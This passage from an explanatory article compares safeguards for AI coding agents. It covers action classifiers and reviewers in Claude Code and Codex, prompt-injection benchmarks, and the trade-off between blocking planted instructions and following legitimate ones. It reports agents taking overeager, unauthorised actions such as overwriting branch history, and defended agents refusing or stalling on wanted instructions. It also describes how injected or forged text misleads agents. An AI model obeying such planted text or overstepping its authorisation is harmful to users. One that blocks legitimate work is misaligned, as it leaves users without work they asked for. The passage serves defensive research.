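The second stage considers only actions that the first has blocked. It can release them but can't block others, so adding it could only reduce false positives and increase misses. The size of that increase is uncertain because 17% of 52 is only nine actions, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. (No whole number out of 52 gives 6.6%, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.) The 52 actions also include only those that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier might miss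 more often.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks the assistant to "clean up the PR" has not asked it to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's prompt, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed its benefits.

The company has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. These attacks were deliberate, so the test doesn't show whether the 17% figure for overeager actions has improved.

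A false positive rate of 0.4% per checked action still causes some friction. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block in 200 checked actions is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ = 55%.

The first stage alone would wrongly block about 17 of the 200. At the company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a block, whether right or wrong. If errors are independent, wrong blocks alone would produce that 10% rate in sessions of only 26 checked actions.

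A wrongful block rarely ends the session. The assistant receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed, or stops if no user is present. This is reasonable for a programmer at a desk, but a job running overnight could lose hours.

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that the feature was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. In August it reported that auto mode had matched or outperformed manual review on every measure. These statements are compatible because the later tests compared auto mode with how people typically review actions, and few people read the fiftieth approval prompt as carefully as the first. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

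### Codex's Auto-review

In OpenAI's equivalent, Codex runs in a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that these limits stay the same and only the reviewer of requests to exceed them changes. The new reviewer is a separate agent that considers the user's intent, the security policy and the action's likely effect.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, users would have had to answer all 720 requests.

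| | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that need no check | Reading files, editing inside the project | Anything the sandbox permits |
| Reviewing model in the published tests | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Harmless or user-approved actions blocked | 0.4% | 0.9% of reviewed requests |
| Overeager actions allowed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
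| Attacks or leaks allowed | 5.7% of synthetic data leaks | 0.7% of synthetic injections in three categories |

These error rates aren't comparable enough to rank the two products. OpenAI calculated its 0.9% from requests that users had approved, and if those users approved requests as readily as Claude Code's users, some of the denials may have been correct. The reviewer also checks only a small share of Codex's actions, so only about 0.07% of all actions ended in a denial. Synthetic overeager actions may be easier to recognise than real ones, which would favour OpenAI in the comparison of misses. The 0.7% covers only running outside code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When OpenAI included destructive deletions and tampering with data, the reviewer missed 9.8% of the injection cases, though the company considers most of those too minor to block. A fair ranking would require testing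 both products against the same attacks, as in the Trajectory Labs test.

Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee. Human and AI testers found cases in which it approved commands it should not have, and it does not check what Codex does inside the sandbox.

Codex can run the tests for the login bug without review, and the operating system blocks the connection if infected code in one of them tries to contact a stranger's server. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier has to classify the test command as safe or unsafe before it runs, unless the user has also turned on the tool's sandbox. Anthropic calls that sandbox safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Codex users face a similar problem when the tests need the network, because Codex then has to get approval from its reviewer, which is also a model.

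## What defences cost in instruction following

A defence that stops an assistant from obeying injected instructions can also stop it from following legitimate ones in a README. Suppose the login project's README has an instruction to run the setup script first, and one of its source files contains the marigold comment. The assistant can follow or ignore each instruction, so there are four possible outcomes.

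| | The assistant follows it | The assistant ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants it followed | The setup script runs and the tests work | The tests fail because nobody ran the setup script |
| The user doesn't want it followed | "Marigold" appears in the summary | The summary describes only the bug fix |

An attack success rate measures only how often an assistant follows malicious instructions, so an assistant that ignored every instruction in every file would have a perfect rate of zero. A utility score can measure whether the assistant follows legitimate instructions in outside text, but only if the tasks depend on them, and in older benchmarks they rarely do. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that a defended assistant can ignore all outside instructions and still complete most of the tasks in AgentDojo.

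*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in small models that handle network faults. When tickets and logs contained planted instructions, the undefended models took an unsafe action 82.5% of the time. A rule that blocked every configuration change cut this to 5.0%, and the models still did something useful in 94.2% of cases. But in ten further scenarios, where someone had properly approved a change, the rule blocked it every time with all three models, a failure that the other scenarios would not have revealed.

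### A permissive policy and a strict one

The following numbers are invented. An assistant reads 1,000 instructions in files, of which the user wants it to follow 990 and ignore 10.

| | Permissive policy | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted instructions ignored | 5 of 990 | 99 of 990 |
| Unwanted instructions followed | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Attack success rate | 40% | 10% |
| Total mistakes | 9 | 100 |

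The strict policy has a much better attack success rate, but it makes eleven times as many mistakes. Which policy is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If ignoring a wanted instruction costs 1 unit and following an unwanted one costs H, the permissive policy costs 5 + 4H and the strict one costs 99 + H. The two are equal when

3H = 94, or H ≈ 31.

If an ignored instruction wastes five minutes of a programmer's time, the strict policy is better only when following an unwanted instruction does more than about two and a half hours' worth of damage. A leaked password would easily do that much damage, but a stray "marigold" would not.

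The answer also depends on how common unwanted instructions are. If only one instruction in 1,000 were unwanted, and each policy's error rates stayed the same, the strict policy would be worthwhile only if H exceeded about 316.

Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, derive a similar rule for deciding whether a model should drop a suspicious passage. Applied to instructions, it says to ignore one when

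α > C_ignore / (C_ignore + C_follow),

where α is the chance that the instruction is unwanted, C_ignore is the cost of wrongly ignoring it, and C_follow is the cost of wrongly following it. If following an unwanted instruction is 100 times as harmful as ignoring a wanted one, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%. In the example, exactly 1% of the instructions are unwanted. An assistant that couldn't tell them apart at all should therefore ignore all 1,000, at a cost of 990 units instead of 1,000.

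The drawbacks of defences vary by instruction, so a single policy for all instructions is probably a poor choice. An assistant could readily follow naming conventions but be suspicious of any instruction to upload a file.

### Tasks that need outside instructions

AgentDyn's 60 tasks cover shopping, GitHub and everyday errands, and each requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from outside text. For example, the agent may need to follow a website's instruction to enter a code that the site has just emailed. In some GitHub tasks, an attempt to upload changes fails with a message to download the latest version first or force an overwrite. The message is legitimate, but forcing an overwrite could destroy a colleague's work, so following even a legitimate instruction may take judgement. AgentDyn combines the tasks with 28 attack goals to make 560 attack cases.

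Most of the results below are for GPT-4o, an old model. The last two rows compare Llama 3.3 70B with Meta-SecAlign, a retrained version of it.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
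| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Classifier that screens tool results | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | Classifier that screens tool results | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | Classifier that screens tool results | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Tool Filter | Chooses the permitted tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Updates rules on tool access during the task | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
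| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks departures from the plan | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Separates planning from reading | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| None (Llama 3.3 70B) | | 10.0% | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign (Llama 3.3 70B) | Trains the model to ignore injections | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

With GPT-4o, every defence that brought the attack success rate below 5% cut the share of tasks completed to 30% or less. The defences that maintained task completion when there was no attack still let through more than a quarter of attacks. Small differences in task completion mean little because each task accounts for 1.7 percentage points. The apparent benefit of prompt sandwiching, for example, comes from six tasks.

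PromptGuard 2 noticeably reduces task completion only under attack. When it detects an injection, it discards the whole tool result, including any information the agent needs. With the classifier on, GPT-4o completed 70.0% of the GitHub tasks with no attack and 17.8% under attack, compared with 66.7% under attack without the classifier.

CaMeL scored zero on AgentDyn because it fixes its plan before reading any outside text, and every AgentDyn task requires the agent to change its plan. The result shows that CaMeL can't do this kind of work, but a team with predictable jobs would learn little from it. Meta-SecAlign's large gain also needs careful interpretation, since its training happened to fix the original Llama model's trouble with calling tools.

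*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against adaptive attacks. On AgentDojo's tasks, it also found the largest losses in task completion where protection against fixed attacks looked strongest. With no attack present, PIGuard and ProtectAI cut the share of tasks completed by a quarter to a half with every model. Progent was a partial exception, lowering completion by at most 7 percentage points while still blocking most attacks. But on AgentDyn, Progent cut GPT-4o mini's completion rate from 46.7% to 6.7%. Most of the difference between the two benchmarks probably comes from AgentDyn's tasks, which are longer and involve more tools, so a defence's measured effect on completion in one benchmark may not apply to other work.

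There is less evidence on programming itself. AgentDyn's GitHub tasks involve managing repositories, such as inviting collaborators and adding keys, rather than fixing code. The comparison of defences closest to programming is *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), which plants adaptive attacks in three existing benchmarks of useful work, including Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks. It found that none of the defences it tested, which included CaMeL, DRIFT and Meta-SecAlign, was consistently both secure and useful.

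### Costs that a completion rate hides

| Cost | Example | How benchmarks measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted instructions ignored | The assistant skips the README's setup script | AgentDyn does so indirectly, when the task then fails |
| Tasks abandoned | The assistant stops after a defence blocks a command | Most report the share of tasks completed |
| Extra questions to the user | The assistant asks for a code it could have looked up | Rarely, though Flowsh counts approvals |
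| Added time or money | A second model checks each step | A few record time or tokens |

The same mistake can be a brief delay or a failed task, depending on whether a user is present. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a user had told to change a password by itself. The original model fetched the verification code and finished the job. After training to resist injections, the model asked the user for the code instead. A benchmark records this as a failed task. A programmer at a desk would lose perhaps half a minute, but a job running overnight might achieve nothing.

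Agents in AgentDyn kept stopping to ask for confirmation, so Li and colleagues told them to finish without asking. This lets the tasks run to the end, but it means the benchmark can't measure one drawback of each defence, which is how often it would interrupt the user. The instruction may also have made the agents more willing to act on planted text.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, whose benchmark counts time and tokens, finds that defences using extra models to supervise actions can slow an agent severely, because the models run one after another. Simple additions to the prompt add almost no time or tokens but offer little protection. Some defences use few tokens because they end the task early, so it is fairer to measure time and tokens per completed task. A defence that halves token use but completes only a quarter as many tasks uses twice as many tokens for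 each one.

Defences can also make an assistant remove instructions that the user wants kept as text but not carried out. If a programmer asks an assistant to correct the grammar in a README, the line "run the setup script first" should still be there afterwards. The attack success rate is the same whether the assistant deletes the line or correctly preserves it, because both count as resisting the instruction.

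Hermon and colleagues designed 1,168 examples to separate these cases. In one, the model must list the universities in a document that also contains the question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that answers "California" has followed the question, one that lists Stanford has treated the question as part of the document, and one that omits Stanford has dropped the text. On editing tasks, a Llama model trained with SecAlign followed only 1.1% of the inserted questions but dropped 53.5% of them from the document.

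Security training can also directly make a model worse at following the user's instructions. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) gave two models a user request to summarise emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither model obeyed any of the requests planted in the emails, but the original Llama 3.3 70B flagged 89.8% of them, while the SecAlign version flagged 54.6%.

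### Whether the trade-off is necessary

The argument that a trade-off is unavoidable relies mainly on comparisons of existing systems. Hermon and colleagues tested 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting, and none did well at both resisting inserted questions and preserving them as text. Llama 3.3 70B resisted 47.8% of the questions and dropped 3.5%. With SecAlign training, it resisted 99.3% but dropped 29.0%.

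This is a pattern in the defences developers have built so far, and it doesn't show that every defence must behave this way. SecAlign trains a model to ignore instructions in data but gives it little reason to use them when a task requires it. When Hermon and colleagues gave a SecAlign model further training that favoured preserving the text over dropping it, the share of inserted questions it dropped while editing fell from 53.5% to 16.8%. The extra training included no editing tasks, and the model still followed fewer than 1% of the inserted questions.

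RAISED applies a similar idea to agents. The model first writes practice tasks, many of which it can complete only by following legitimate guidance in a tool result. It then learns to respond to an injected version of each task as it originally responded to the clean version. With Gemma 4 12B on AgentDyn, this cut the attack success rate from 53.4% to 1.6%, while task completion without attacks fell only from 61.7% to 60.0%. The method behind Meta-SecAlign cut attack success to 1.0%, but task completion fell to 45.6%. Most of that loss in task completion was therefore avoidable for this model and these attacks, none of which adapted to the defence.

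Two other training methods resisted adaptive attacks better. *SecOPD* reduced the success rate of one such attack to 9.0%, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign, and its average utility across seven benchmarks was 88.1%, the same as the undefended model's. Another training method in the same study lowered average utility to 83.1%. *SecPO* (2026) reports a highest attack success rate of 13.3% across three adaptive attacks, and utility similar to the undefended model's on nine benchmarks. These results are good evidence that security training needn't damage general ability, but weaker evidence that models still follow wanted instructions in files, because ordinary tests of mathematics or tool use may not contain any.

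Newer models have also improved on both measures without an added defence. On AgentDyn, Claude Sonnet 3.5 completed 60.0% of tasks and had an attack success rate of 11.9%, while Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% and had an attack success rate of 0.9%. GPT-5 mini completed more tasks than GPT-4o (65.0% against 53.3%) and had a lower attack success rate (0.4% against 37.8%). Li and colleagues suspect that developers had trained the newer models on this well-known attack. But attacks that the researchers adapted by hand to the scenarios succeeded only 3.0% of the time against Sonnet 4.5 and 2.1% against GPT-5 mini.

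These gains show that a team can improve both security and task completion by changing models. They don't show that security training leaves task completion unharmed, because the models differ in other ways too, and Sonnet 4.5 might have completed even more tasks without that training. After a change of model, an old defence may no longer be worth using. With GPT-4o, DRIFT lowered the attack success rate by 37 percentage points and task completion by 23. With Sonnet 4.5, it lowered the attack success rate by less than one point, but task completion fell from 71.7% to 28.3%. Few teams would accept that, unless stronger attacks revealed a much larger benefit.

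Better models and training help an assistant tell wanted instructions from unwanted ones. As long as it makes mistakes, someone has to decide how cautious it should be when unsure, and the calculation with the permissive and strict policies still applies.

### What the user's intent can settle

Knowing more about what the user authorised can reduce both kinds of mistake. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 scenarios in areas such as email and coding, where a user lets an agent handle certain requests from a colleague, who later asks for something outside that permission. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the unauthorised request 29.9% of the time when there were no earlier requests, and 7.0% of the time after one to ten legitimate ones. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. Both models still carried out more than 90% of authorised requests.

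Stating the limits plainly can help even more. In another experiment, each email thread contained an authorised request and an unauthorised request to contact an outsider. GPT-5.4 contacted the outsider in 34% of cases, but in none when the user had said that external messages needed approval. The same statement reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 65% to 12%. The models still completed nearly all the authorised requests.

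However, the user's intent is less useful when the user has left the decision to someone else's text. Ma and colleagues compared requests that name the action with open requests, such as doing everything on a to-do list at a web address. A fixed attack on undefended GPT-4o mini succeeded 87.5% of the time on open requests, 63.9% when the user named the action but left some details to outside text, and 43.3% when the request specified everything. "Get this project running" is also an open request, because the assistant knows the user's goal but has to learn from the repository which commands will achieve it.

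Wang and colleagues suggest narrowing the problem by asking what the author of a text has the authority to decide. Job applicants may describe their qualifications in a résumé, but they can't decide that the company will hire them. Similarly, someone who reports a bug can say which version of a library fails, but can't approve a change to the project's security settings. This would let an assistant use most of a bug report while ignoring commands that go beyond the reporter's role. The rule requires the assistant to know who wrote the text, and it doesn't help if a legitimate author lies about a fact.

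That last problem is the basis of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument that some trade-off will remain. Suppose a comment on a pull request says that the maintainers have agreed to remove a failing test, and the user wants the assistant to do whatever the maintainers decided. The assistant's input is the same whether the comment is true or forged, so it must remove the test with the same probability, p, in both cases. The chance of a mistake is p if the comment is forged and 1 − p if it is true. These add up to 1 however capable the model is, so making one mistake less likely makes the other more likely by the same amount.

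The proof is sound, but the paper's title is broader than the proof supports. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof doesn't show such indistinguishable cases will always exist. If the assistant can check the maintainers' decision in a record that outsiders can't edit, the two cases no longer look the same.

NetInjectBench tested a check of this kind. Before any configuration change, ordinary code compared the device, the change and the time with a separate approval record. The check allowed all 30 approved changes, and none of the 240 attacks led to an unsafe action. The design made this result almost certain, because the attackers could write in tickets and logs but not in the approval record. Many companies could set up the same separation, but they would have to keep the records accurate. Few projects have approval records detailed enough to cover every line in a README.

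If there is no such record, the assistant can ask the user, but that helps only if the user knows the answer or checks. Claude Code's users approve more than nine in ten of its permission prompts, so many would probably approve removing the test without checking what the maintainers had decided.
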